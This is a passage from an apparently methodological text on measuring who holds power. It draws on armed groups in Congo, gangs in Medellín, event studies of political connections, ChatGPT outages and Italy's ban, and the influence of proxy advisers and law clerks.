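A group that passes several of these tests in the same place for a long time very probably rules it. (Spending is also the easiest test to apply to an AI agent that holds a company's payment credentials.)

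### Illegal taxes in eastern Congo

The economist Mancur Olson used the term *stationary bandit* for an armed group that stays in one place and taxes the people there. Unlike a raider, it earns more when residents produce more, so it has a reason to protect them. Sánchez de la Sierra counted an armed group as a stationary bandit if it held a stable monopoly of violence in a place, usually for at least six months.

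No government statistics cover such groups, so his surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages reconstructing its history for each year from 1995 to 2013. They also covered the 411 mines linked to the villages. In each village they trained local "history specialists", separately interviewed six to eight randomly chosen households, and compared the specialists' and households' accounts at a day-long meeting.

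Armed groups may settle in richer villages for many reasons, so a correlation between wealth and armed rule would prove little. Sánchez de la Sierra therefore used price changes that began abroad. In 2000, Sony's announcement of the PlayStation 2 set off speculation in coltan, an ore used in electronics, and its price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing the same year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, as investors sought a safe asset.

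Gold is easier for miners to hide than coltan. A miner can dig up to fifty kilograms of coltan a day, which carriers then have to take past any roadblock on the way out. A day's gold weighs at most ten grams, and miners often swallow it to smuggle it to town. An armed group that wants revenue should therefore tax coltan at the mine, but collect revenue from gold in the villages where miners' families spend their money.

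The estimates use the same difference-in-differences method as Baland and Robinson did in Chile, with the mineral's price in the United States in place of the reform. The table shows how much a doubling of the price raised the chance of each outcome, in percentage points. The published coefficients are for the logarithm of the price, so the table multiplies them by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. An asterisk marks estimates that are not significant at the 5 per cent level.

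| | Coltan, at mines | Coltan, in villages | Gold, at mines | Gold, in villages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An armed group controls the place | +5 | +3* | +3* | +8 |
| An armed group provides protection | +4 | +1* | +3* | +10 |
| An armed group taxes the mineral as it leaves | +4 | | −3* | |

Armed groups moved to the mines when coltan became valuable and to the villages when gold did. This contrast is less clear than the reported statistical significance suggests, because the standard errors are about 2 to 3 points and the estimates for mines and villages overlap. Still, a general rise in wealth or disorder would not easily explain why the groups' location depended on the mineral. The coltan effect was concentrated near airstrips, from which traders flew the ore out.

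Higher gold prices led armed groups to set up tax offices in the villages. When coltan prices rose, they closed village tax offices and courts, presumably because they could raise money more easily at the mines. The groups had merely changed how they raised revenue, but a researcher who looked only for courts and offices might have concluded that they were losing power.

### The gangs of Medellín

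Medellín, in Colombia, has a much stronger government than eastern Congo. The city collects ample taxes and has about as many police officers per resident as Los Angeles. Yet more than 350 street gangs, known as *combos*, occupy virtually every low- and middle-income neighbourhood. For *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses there in 2019 about what the combo and the state each do.

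The survey listed 17 common problems, 12 for residents and five for business owners, and asked how often the state and the combo step in. "Never" counted as 0, "occasionally" as 0.33, "frequently" as 0.66 and "always" as 1. The averages for some of the items were:

| Situation | State | Combo |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is making noise | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| There is domestic violence | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Someone steals a car or motorbike | 0.46 | 0.43 |
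| Someone must prevent a theft | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Someone refuses to pay a big debt | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Average of all 17 items | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Each actor's index is the unweighted average of its 17 scores. *Relative state governance* is the state's index minus the combo's, and runs from −1 to 1. It was negative in 31 per cent of neighbourhoods, where residents found the combo more responsive than the state.

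The result depends on the list of questions. A researcher who asked only about debts would conclude that gangs govern Medellín, while one who asked only about noise would conclude that the state does. Blattman and colleagues left out services such as roads and rubbish collection because gangs almost never provide them. The gap of 0.07 therefore reflects only who keeps order, and an index of everything a government does would favour the state much more.

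In the same survey, about 85 per cent of respondents said the combo charged a regular security fee in their neighbourhood, but only a quarter of businesses and a tenth of residents said they were charged it themselves. About half expected threats or assault if they refused to pay, while others thought the combo would only stop protecting them. The fee can therefore be a tax or a voluntary payment for protection, depending on what happens to people who refuse.

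Larger mafia-like groups supply the combos with drugs, but most combos choose their own leaders and keep their own profits, so they seem to rule their few blocks independently.

### What happened when the police came closer

If gangs rule because the state is absent, more state presence should push them out. In 1987, Medellín's council redrew the city's six districts as 16, creating 13 new internal borders. Police stations and the offices that settle disputes served only their own district, so some blocks now depended on a more distant station than blocks across the street. Over the next three decades, the number of police per resident more than doubled and the security budget grew almost twentyfold, so the difference in distance mattered more.

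Blattman and colleagues matched about 570 pairs of nearby blocks on opposite sides of a new border. They then estimated

Δ*Y* = *a* + *β*Δ*d* + controls + error,

where Δ*Y* is the difference in outcomes between the two blocks and Δ*d* is how much closer to the state, in hundreds of metres, the border left one of them. The design resembles a regression discontinuity, except that the "dose" varies along the border. At the median difference of about 400 metres, the state's index was 11 per cent higher on the closer block, which is not statistically significant. The combo's index was 24 per cent higher (*p* = 0.03).

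So the gangs did more where the state was closer. Combo leaders gave a reason in interviews. Their main income comes from selling drugs, and disorder brings police into the neighbourhood, so they keep the streets calm to protect their sales. The researchers put this into a model in which the gang's response to one more unit of state governance is

(*λπ* − *γ*) / (2*β* − *δπ*).

Here *π* is what the gang can earn from drugs and other illegal business on the block, *γ* measures how easily the state's services replace the gang's, and *λ* measures how much an increase in state presence raises the gang's payoff from governing. *β* is how fast the price of protection falls as the gang supplies more, and *δ* is negative if each extra bit of governing protects profits less than the last. The response is −*γ*/2*β* when *π* is zero, so the gang governs less. If *π* is large and *λ* is positive, the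 gang governs more.

The data partly support this. The gangs' response was about 60 per cent stronger on blocks whose location predicted drug profits one standard deviation above average, and it disappeared on blocks two standard deviations below average. However, in the simplest version of the model, *λ* is positive only where the gang already governs more than the state, and the 2019 survey found that the state governed more in most neighbourhoods.

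The main estimate is also uncertain. When the researchers matched each block to the nearest one across any new border, the estimate fell by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. No block-level record of gangs exists from before 2019, so nobody can check whether the two sides were alike in this respect in 1987. However, the blocks were similar on 15 of 17 other characteristics, and a simulation with 1,500 random pairings inside the same district rarely produced an effect as large.

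In an earlier version of the paper, Blattman and colleagues also reported an experiment in which the city intensified its services in selected neighbourhoods for two years. Gang rule did not decrease. However, on average residents did not rate the state's governance any higher after the experiment, so the null result provides little evidence about how gangs respond to a stronger state.

### Getting truthful answers

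People who live under an armed ruler have good reasons to lie about it. Blattman and colleagues interviewed respondents anonymously, alone and indoors, but a frightened person may still say that no one collects fees.

A *list experiment* hides each person's answer. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups and shows the first group four harmless statements, such as "I took a bus this week". The second group sees the same four plus "I paid the gang this month". Respondents say only how many statements are true, not which ones. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, about 20 per cent of people paid the gang.

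This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of one statement, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points. Asking the same 2,000 people directly would reduce it to 0.9 points, so the list needs about 25 times as many respondents to be equally precise. The list also exposes anyone for whom all five statements are true. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements so that few people would accept all of them or reject all of them.

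Another technique, *randomised response*, has respondents toss a coin that only they can see. In a common version, those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. If 60 per cent say "yes", about 50 points come from heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 20 per cent of people paid.

Blattman and colleagues used both techniques to ask about paying the combo. The list experiment's results were too noisy to be of much use. Randomised response gave a payment rate of 22.6 per cent for businesses and 6 per cent for households, compared with 19.4 and 7.8 per cent for direct questions. Neither difference is statistically significant, so there is no clear sign of widespread lying.

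The border comparison also assumes that people far from a police station are no more reluctant to talk about the combo than people close to one. Otherwise fear alone could make gangs seem to govern more near the police. The researchers say that the gap between the two ways of asking is not significantly related to distance, and that any bias probably makes their estimate too low. But the relationship is marked as significant in their table, and the table's labels imply the opposite direction from the text. The assumption may well hold, but this check does not establish it.

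Records that do not depend on anyone's honesty are a useful complement to what people report. In Congo, villagers remembered mineral prices so unreliably that the local gold price they recalled sometimes exceeded the American price, so Sánchez de la Sierra used the American price instead. Satellite images show the capital of North Kivu province growing brighter at night in 2000, as one would expect during a coltan boom. In Medellín, police later seized more drugs in the places that the researchers had predicted would be good for selling them.

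Rulers can be wrong about their own power, too. Combo leaders said that governing won them residents' loyalty. But on blocks where a combo governed more because the state was closer, the survey found that trust in the combo did not rise, and that it fell near the best drug markets.

### Rulers whom the state tolerates

A government can tolerate another ruler, share the proceeds or use that ruler for its own ends, but the Medellín index treats the state and the gang as rivals. A former prison gang leader told the researchers that combos make deals with ordinary patrol officers, who then leave them alone until trouble brings in other units. The overlap between the state and other rulers was greater in Congo. Of 615 episodes in which a stationary bandit held a village, 26 per cent involved units of the national army, whose members ran protection rackets for private gain. In about 45 per cent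 of episodes, the bandits left the traditional chief in place and ruled through him.

A relative index hides such arrangements. It is zero when the state and the gang both score 0.6 and when both score 0.1, although the first place has two active rulers and the second has hardly any. Both scores rose on the blocks closer to Medellín's police, but the gang's rose more, so the relative index would make the state appear to be losing ground. Reporting the two scores separately avoids this mistake.

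Colombia's national politics shows why a government might leave another ruler in place. *The Monopoly of Violence* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos, 2013) studies the paramilitaries, private armies that had fought left-wing guerrillas and set out around 2001 to influence national elections. It compares municipalities with more and less paramilitary activity before and after that change. Parties outside the two traditional ones gained more votes in Senate elections where the paramilitaries were strong.

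In their model, armed groups deliver votes to a candidate they like, which gives him less reason to remove them once he is in office. The model therefore predicts that paramilitaries will last longest where they delivered votes to a sympathetic president, especially in places where he would otherwise have done badly. The data fit both predictions. The economists also found that senators who owed more of their support to paramilitary areas tended to vote the paramilitaries' way on matters the groups cared about, such as the terms offered to those who laid down their arms. This suggests an exchange of favours.

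Votes alone cannot prove coercion. People who had suffered guerrilla attacks may have sincerely wanted a hard line, and they may have lived where paramilitaries were strong. Their senators would then have been following their constituents' wishes, and the paramilitaries would have gotten the votes they wanted without influencing them. Criminal cases are stronger evidence because they can uncover the deals themselves. Colombian courts later convicted dozens of members of Congress for ties to the paramilitaries.

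### Force that nobody has to use

If everyone in a neighbourhood knows that the gang beats people who refuse to pay, nobody refuses and no beatings take place, so the crime statistics look the same as in a neighbourhood without a gang. The Medellín survey avoids this problem by asking what would happen to someone who refused, since people still expect punishment even when it is rare. Combos also have a reason to avoid killings, which bring in specialised police units that they find hard to bribe or intimidate.

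Violence can be a sign that a ruler is losing control. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues studied a military operation in Congo that stopped rebels from taxing villages. The rebels then plundered the people they had preferred to tax. Where the government negotiated with the rebels instead, they did not turn to plunder, but the deals damaged the government's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form. A researcher who measured rebel power by the number of attacks would have concluded that it was rising just as the rebels lost their tax base.

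Sánchez de la Sierra's surveyors recorded 931 attacks on villages, and most of the attackers did not rule the village they attacked. When the price of coltan rose sharply, so did the share of coltan areas that were attacked, as groups fought over the mines. Attacks in these data mostly show where control was contested, while the tax records show who ruled where control was settled.

The Colombian study mainly measured paramilitary strength by the number of recorded attacks, so it could have counted municipalities where the paramilitaries ruled without opposition as places where they were weak. If so, the comparison group included some of their strongholds, and the study probably understates how many votes they delivered.

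## What happens when the suspected power-holder is removed

A person whose power rests on advice or favours may collect no taxes and command no gunmen, but researchers can still study what happens when that person suddenly disappears. Decisions that depended on the person's wishes should change, while others should continue as before.

The removal has to be a surprise, because people who see it coming adjust beforehand. Its cause also has to be unrelated to the outcome being studied, which rules out cases such as a minister who resigns over a failing policy. Heart attacks, plane crashes and technical faults in a computer service usually qualify.

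### How an event study works

Policy can take years to change, and by then much else has happened. Share prices react within hours, so economists often study companies that would gain from the person's favour. An *event study* measures how their prices move around a dated event, in four steps:

1. Estimate the *expected return*, the change in a share's price that would have occurred without the event. The usual way is to fit a line to earlier data: expected return = *a* + *b* × market return.
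2. Subtract the expected return from the actual one. The difference is the *abnormal return*.
3. Choose the *window*, the days over which to add up abnormal returns. A short window can miss early leaks, while a long one lets in unrelated news.
4. Compare companies connected to the person with companies that are not.

Suppose a connected company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market (*a* = 0, *b* = 1.2). When the news breaks, the market falls by 1 per cent and the shares fall by 4 per cent. The expected return is −1.2 per cent, so the abnormal return is −2.8 percentage points. If unconnected companies have an average abnormal return of −0.8 percentage points, the estimated effect of the connection is −2 percentage points.

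If the event moved the whole market, subtracting the market's movement removes part of the effect. One remedy is to predict the local market's movement from foreign markets and subtract that prediction instead.

### Rumours about Soeharto's health

Fisman (2001), in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, applied the method to Soeharto, the Indonesian ruler whose mayors stayed in office after his fall. Rumours about his health reached the Jakarta stock exchange six times between January 1995 and April 1997. The study covers 79 firms in the country's largest business groups. Consultants in Jakarta had scored each group from 1 to 5 on how far its profits depended on political connections. Companies owned by Soeharto's children or his old allies scored 5.

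In all six episodes, firms with higher scores did worse. Each extra point on the scale went with an additional loss of between 0.24 and 0.95 percentage points, although only three of the six estimates are significant at the 5 per cent level. Some rumours were more alarming than others. Fisman measured how seriously investors took each one by the fall in the Jakarta market, after removing the part that other Asian markets predicted. With all six episodes combined, the estimate is

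extra return per point on the scale = −0.19 + 0.28 × net market return.

A rumour only raises the chance that a ruler will go, so to estimate the full value of the connections, Fisman asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would have dropped if Soeharto had died suddenly. Their most common answer was 20 per cent. The formula then gives −0.19 + 0.28 × (−20), or an extra loss of about 5.8 percentage points for each step on the scale. The scale has four steps from bottom to top, so the best-connected firms would have lost about 23 percentage points more than the least connected.

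Fisman warns that this figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data. The formula implies that even the worst of the six rumours lowered the market by only about 3 per cent, so the estimate is valid only if the same linear relationship holds for a fall seven times as large. Even if it does, the coefficient of 0.28 has a standard error of 0.11, which leaves a range from about 6 to 40 percentage points. The study is good evidence that connections to Soeharto were valuable, but weak evidence that they made up a quarter of a firm's value.

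Fisman tested whether the share prices of politically connected firms fall more on any bad news. He looked at the week after the government floated the currency in August 1997 and the days after sharp falls in the American market, neither of which had much to do with Soeharto's survival. In both cases, a firm's score for political connections was unrelated to its return.

Soeharto's removal in May 1998 was a much worse test than the rumours. Investors had expected it for months, the currency had collapsed, there were riots, and few shares were being traded. His successor was a longtime associate, so the connections may have kept some of their value. Fisman found no systematic relationship between firms' scores and their returns in that period. A researcher who had studied only the fall might have concluded that the connections were worthless.

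Share prices reflect investors' beliefs about power, which can be wrong. Investors have more reason to be careful than Floyd Hunter's informants in Atlanta, because they lose money when they are wrong. But the consultants who scored the firms and the investors who traded their shares belonged to the same business community and may have heard the same gossip. Two of the six rumours also preceded the seminar for which the consultants compiled their scores, so the consultants may already have known which shares had fallen. Confirming that the favours were real therefore requires other evidence.

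### Politicians who died suddenly

Faccio and Parsley (2007), in *Sudden Deaths*, looked for such evidence in a much larger sample of 122 sudden deaths of politicians in office around the world since 1973. They excluded deaths from illnesses that give investors time to adjust, such as cancer. They counted a company as connected if its headquarters were in the town where the politician was born or lived.

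The 8,191 companies that met this definition lost an average of 1.7 per cent of their value relative to the market. Many must have had no real connection to the politician, especially when the politician lived in a city such as Tokyo, so including them probably makes the estimate too small. The companies' sales then grew more slowly and their access to credit worsened, which suggests that investors had been reacting to the loss of real benefits. Share prices fell further in industries over which the politician had jurisdiction and in highly corrupt countries.

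An office-holder's death removes the person but leaves the office for someone else to fill. Brian Roberts found in a 1990 study that when the American senator Henry Jackson died suddenly, shares of companies with ties to him fell, while shares of companies tied to his successor on the Senate Armed Services Committee rose. Much of the power therefore seems to have belonged to the committee seat. Boeing, the company closest to Jackson, had other major news at the same time, which makes the evidence somewhat less clear.

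*Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, compares economic growth before and after national leaders died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Because a new leader may be better or worse than the old one, the average change in growth could be zero even if leaders matter a great deal. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth shifted in either direction by more than it normally would. It did, and the effect was strongest in autocracies, where few rules constrain the leader. This is what we would expect if leaders with fewer formal limits have more power to affect growth.

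A death can also leave policy unchanged because an heir takes over. When Cosimo de' Medici died in 1464, his son Piero succeeded him as head of the family and its faction. Comparing Florentine policy just before and after his death would probably understate Cosimo's power, since the network he had built still existed.

### When ChatGPT goes offline

The same design works for an AI service that suddenly stops. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that share trading fell significantly below its usual level during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just released news. The eight outages between February and August 2023 fell on different days and at different hours, so regular trading patterns are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers also searched the news to make sure that no other service had failed at the same time.

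The size of the effect is less certain. Two articles from the researchers' university give different figures: *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) puts the fall in trading at roughly 10 per cent of average volume, while the later *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) puts it at about 6 per cent. According to Chong, trading did not drop markedly until about 30 minutes after an outage began, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to digest information, not to place orders.

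Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied trading by small investors during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. She compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same stock at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Small investors' trading fell by 5.6 per cent in volume and 6.3 per cent in number of trades. Excluding company news days, major economic announcements or outages shorter than half an hour hardly changes the results.

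The placebo test is less reassuring. When He dated each outage one day early, the estimated fall in volume was 0.019, against 0.044 for the real outages. The placebo estimate is more than two-fifths of the real one, and for the number of trades it is more than half. He counts the test as passed because the placebo estimate is not statistically significant, but the real and placebo estimates are too imprecise to show that they differ. Small investors very probably trade less when ChatGPT is down, but the true fall could easily be half the headline figure.

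Investors can also switch to another chatbot, which would make the estimates too low. Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic address this in a March 2026 paper, which LeCompte (2026) describes in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* They use outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to examine how shares react to recent news.

He concludes that ChatGPT gives many people similar ideas and so makes them trade alike. During ChatGPT outages, the prices of different shares moved together less. A single common factor explained 11 per cent of the variation in returns across the market, compared with 17 per cent at other times. The evidence from the trades themselves is weaker, because the balance between buying and selling became more variable during outages, but by less than 2 per cent. The study also has no record of what anyone asked ChatGPT or what it answered, and it infers disagreement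 among investors from trading volume.

Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the sentiment of AI answers about shares correlates with abnormal returns on the same day. This could mean that investors follow the answers, but good news about a company would also make the answers more positive and raise the share price.

### Italy's four-week ban

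On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority found that it had broken privacy law. The service returned on 28 April. Companies and programmers had little warning, and the block was unrelated to the state of the Italian economy.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 Italian companies with 228 others in Europe of similar size, profitability and industry. After Italy banned ChatGPT, Italian companies in the industries where it can do the most tasks, such as information and professional services, underperformed by about 9 per cent. The ban had no significant effect on the Italian market as a whole. In a placebo test, the companies in those industries did not underperform on the day in August 2022 when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's debt, so they were not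 just more sensitive to bad news about Italy.

The 9 per cent is too large to be the value of four weeks' use, because a company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about half a per cent of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Prices also did not rebound in the two months after the service returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had become worried about how Italy would regulate AI. If so, the share prices mostly reflected investors' beliefs about the regulator's power.

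Their comparison of financial analysts is closer to a test of reliance. Analysts based in Italy lost access, while those abroad who covered the same Italian companies did not. During the ban, the analysts in Italy became 10.9 per cent less likely to issue a forecast, relative to those abroad. Because both groups followed the same companies, changes in the companies' fortunes cannot explain the difference.

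Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy, France and Portugal, and matched the Italians with similar users in the other two countries. Italian output, measured by new projects and changes to code, fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban. It fell by 15.2 per cent among the newest quarter of users and did not change significantly among more experienced users.

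Instead of using a placebo date, the study checks whether the countries were already diverging in the eight weeks before the ban. None of the weekly differences is statistically significant, but the Italians' relative output was about 6 per cent higher in early February than in the last week before the ban, a gap as large as the estimated effect. The estimated effect is a fall of about 4 per cent when measured against only the last four weeks before the ban. Italian output returned to its earlier level once ChatGPT was available again. This is part of the evidence for a real effect, because a slow decline with some other cause would probably have continued.

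Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether developers got around the ban. The effect was similar for programming languages that GitHub's own coding assistant supported and for those it did not, which suggests that few developers switched to it. The results were also similar for the first week alone, before many people could have disguised their location.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the same ban on the same site but reached a different result from Bonabi and colleagues. Bonabi and colleagues report that the pair compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it and found no significant overall effect on output, although less experienced users produced more and better code without ChatGPT. Bertomeu and colleagues describe an earlier version of the study, in which output fell and then recovered within days as searches for ways around the block increased. Bonabi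 and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short period, which may miss effects that take time to appear, but their own estimate is largest in the first week, at about 8 per cent. The results probably also differ because the studies counted different users and activities.

### Why reliance is weaker than power

An outage can show that people rely on a service, but it does not show that the provider controls what they do with it. Chong cites earlier research that found share trading fell by 3 to 7 per cent on the first full day of a power cut affecting 0.5 per cent of American electricity customers. Those losses are similar to the ones during ChatGPT outages, although electricity companies do not choose which shares people buy.

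In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work for four days without AI chatbots and keep a diary. Some put off tasks until they could use the chatbots again, or sent emails in less polished English. They compared the experience to living without a dishwasher, a car or Google. With ten people and no comparison group, the study cannot measure how much work suffered, but it shows the kind of dependence an outage reveals. Participants mostly missed speed and convenience. Some also felt they understood their work better and that the results were more their own, which suggests that the chatbots had been shaping the content too.

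Reliance on a service can still give power to whoever can switch it off, because they can demand something in return for leaving it on. In Italy, the data protection authority could restrict ChatGPT and OpenAI could withdraw it. OpenAI added age checks and new privacy rights to get the authority's restriction lifted. This power belongs to whoever controls access, whatever the chatbot's answers contain.

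Power over a decision also requires that the decision follow what the suspected power-holder wants or recommends. An outage is a poor test of this. If an office approves fewer grants while its AI system is down, the staff may be working more slowly, or they may be choosing differently. Even if they are choosing differently, the reason may be that they are less careful without help.

### A new version that no user chose

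A stronger test compares decisions before and after a change in the service's answers, while the service keeps running. AI companies regularly replace one version of a model with another, often without asking its users. If decisions shift in the same direction as the answers, the model was influencing what was decided.

| How staff use the system | During an outage | After a change of version |
|---|---|---|
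| They ignore it | No change | No change |
| They use it to work faster but decide for themselves | Fewer decisions, similar in content | Similar decisions |
| They follow its recommendations | Fewer decisions, or different ones | Decisions shift with the recommendations |

Suppose an AI system advises a ministry on grant applications. The old version recommends approving 60 of every 100 and the new version approves of only 50, given similar applications. The staff approved 58 before the change and 50 after it. Another ministry, which kept the old version, went from 58 to 57. A difference-in-differences comparison puts the effect on the first ministry at −7, and dividing it by the change in recommendations gives

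(−8 − (−1)) / (50 − 60) = 0.7.

About 70 per cent of the change in the recommendations passed through to decisions. A figure near zero would mean that the staff were deciding for themselves, no matter how much they complained during the last outage.

The researcher can also run both versions on the same applications and mark the ones where they disagree. The staff's decisions should shift on these applications and stay the same on the rest. The rest serve as a placebo group, since a shift there would point to another cause, such as a new minister or a smaller budget.

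The test works only if the model version changes for reasons unrelated to the decisions. If the developer updated the model because the law on grants had changed, the staff might have changed their decisions anyway. If users can keep the old version, those who like the new answers will switch first, and a researcher who compares the two groups would mistake agreement with the new version for its influence. In that case, the researcher should compare decisions before and after the date the new version became the default, regardless of which version each person went on to use.

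A new version may also be faster or give more convincing explanations, so that staff use it more than they used the old one. The ratio then reflects both the change in the advice and a change in how closely staff follow it. Comparing several updates would help, particularly if some made the system stricter and others made it more lenient.

A null result is informative only if the versions make different recommendations. If an update left the recommendations unchanged, a ministry's decisions would not shift even if it copied every one of them.

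## Measuring the influence of advisers who have no vote

Few advisers die suddenly, and few change overnight as an AI model can, so researchers usually have to measure influence while the adviser stays in place. The easiest measure is how often officials follow the adviser's recommendations. Like the share of drafts that a minister signs, it does not distinguish influence from agreement.

### Contested cases

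Suppose that officials follow an adviser in 94 per cent of cases, and that they would have made the same choice without advice in 85 per cent. Only the remaining 15 per cent of cases were contested. The advice moved nine of those 15 points, or 60 per cent. In general,

share of contested cases moved = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

where *A*₀ is the rate of agreement without the advice and *A*₁ the rate with it.

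The *override rate*, the share of cases in which a human decides against a recommendation, is 6 per cent here. An adviser with no influence could have the same rate as one with a great deal of influence.

| Agreement without advice | Agreement with advice | Override rate | Contested cases moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 94% | 6% | 0 of 6 |
| 85% | 94% | 6% | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| 50% | 94% | 6% | 44 of 50 (88%) |

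The 60 per cent is a net figure. Some officials may distrust the adviser and drop an option because the adviser recommends it. If the advice brought 11 decisions into line with the adviser's recommendations and pushed two out of line, the formula would still give nine out of 15, even though the advice had changed 13 decisions.

The hard part is finding out what officials would have decided without advice. The cleanest method is to withhold the advice at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data from such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature alone or to demand cash bail. A scoring tool uses age and criminal record to predict missed court dates and new crimes, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the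 recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random.

Without the tool, the judge's decision differed from its recommendation in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, so it changed the decision in roughly a fifth of the cases where the two would otherwise have differed. The standard error of 2.0 points gives a range of about 6 to 32 per cent for that share. An auditor who looked only at the cases with the tool would have seen the judge follow its recommendation about three times in four.

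A judge who sees the tool's recommendation in half of her cases may learn how it treats certain defendants and apply that to the other half. Her decisions in those cases would then reflect the advice too, and the trial would understate its influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed this did not happen, and they analyzed only each person's first arrest to make the assumption more plausible.

When the decision is a number, laboratory experiments often measure the *weight on advice*:

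weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 20 per cent, hears an adviser put it at 40 and settles on 30, she has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and a weight of one means she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and erratic when the two are close. An average weight of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway or that half the people adopted the advice and the rest ignored it.

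The experiment can distort the result. People who have just written down an estimate may stick to it, which lowers the measured weight of the advice. Others would have revised their estimate without any advice, so a careful experiment includes a group that reconsiders without receiving advice.

### A firm that advises shareholders

Outside experiments, researchers can sometimes find a rule that abruptly changes an adviser's recommendation. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) has no vote at company meetings, but it advises investment funds on how to vote at almost 40,000 of them a year. These funds hold shares in so many companies that they have little reason to study each vote.

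Proposals that ISS opposes get much less support, but both ISS and the shareholders would dislike a bad proposal. ISS made this argument in 2012, when it told regulators that many investors share its principles.

Malenko and Shen tested this claim in a 2016 paper, which they summarised in a 2018 letter to the American securities regulator. They studied the non-binding votes in which American shareholders approve or reject executives' pay. In 2010 and 2011, ISS first checked whether a company's one-year and three-year share returns were both below the median for its industry, and examined the pay package closely only if they were. The chance of a negative recommendation was therefore about 10 per cent for companies just above the cut-off and 25 per cent for those just below it.

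Malenko and Shen used this cut-off in a fuzzy regression discontinuity and estimate that a negative recommendation lowered support by 25 percentage points. This is a large effect because companies often change their pay practices after more than 20 per cent of shareholders vote against them. The effect was stronger in companies where many institutions held small or short-lived stakes and so had the least reason to do their own research.

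The recommendation changed for only about 15 in every 100 companies at the cut-off, so the 25 points correspond to a fall of under four points in average support there. The method divides that fall by 0.15, which would also multiply any unrelated difference between the two groups almost sevenfold, so the placebo checks are essential. Support did not jump at the old cut-off in 2012, when ISS dropped the rule. It also did not jump in votes on directors, which the rule had never covered. Companies could not easily place themselves on the favourable side of the cut-off, since the median depends on every competitor's share price.

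ISS also sells its clients a research report on each company, and a closer review may have made that report more critical even when the recommendation stayed positive. If so, the estimated effect of the recommendation includes some of the report's effect, although both are forms of ISS influence.

Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, estimate a smaller effect, with an ISS recommendation shifting only 6 to 10 per cent of votes in uncontested elections of company directors. The association was much larger before they adjusted for facts about the director and the company that investors care about.

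Part of the gap may arise because shareholders have firmer views about directors than about pay packages. But Malenko and Shen cite a study by Bach and Metzger that used a different method and also estimated the effect of ISS at 25 per cent for director elections, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The adjustment probably matters more. Suppose ISS recommends against a director because he missed most board meetings, and a fund votes against him because ISS told it about his absences. Once the researcher adjusts for attendance, this vote no longer counts towards ISS's influence, although the fund would have voted differently without ISS. Choi and colleagues conclude that much of ISS's influence comes from gathering the facts its clients consider important. Their figure is closer to what the recommendation adds beyond those facts. The 25 points are the better estimate of ISS's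 total effect on pay votes in 2010 and 2011.

The simple association between recommendations and pay votes was 23 to 25 points, almost the same as the estimate from the cut-off. Agreement was a good guide to influence in this case, but agreement alone could not have shown that. Malenko, in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, warns against applying the result to other kinds of votes, other years or companies far from the cut-off.

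An adviser can also move votes without preferring a particular outcome. In the model in *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (Malenko, Malenko and Spatt, 2021), the adviser wants only to sell reports. Nobody would buy them if every vote's outcome were certain, so the adviser profits from opposing the likely winner too often, which makes votes closer. Shareholders who support management against the adviser's recommendation may be correcting for this slant, in which case a high override rate would not mean that they were careless or biased.

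### Law clerks and their justices

US Supreme Court clerks help the justices with research and drafting, and usually serve for only a year, so researchers can check whether a justice's votes shift when new clerks arrive. But justices choose their own clerks. A justice who is becoming more conservative may hire conservative clerks and cast conservative votes even if the clerks have no influence.

*Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making* used the political leanings of 532 former clerks and estimated that the clerks' ideology had about a third as much effect on votes as the justices' own. It controlled for the justices' policy preferences only in a general way. In *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*, Black and Boyd objected that earlier studies had not accounted for other reasons a justice might have acted the same way without the clerk.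 They used Justice Harry Blackmun's private papers to control for justices' initial inclinations in each case.

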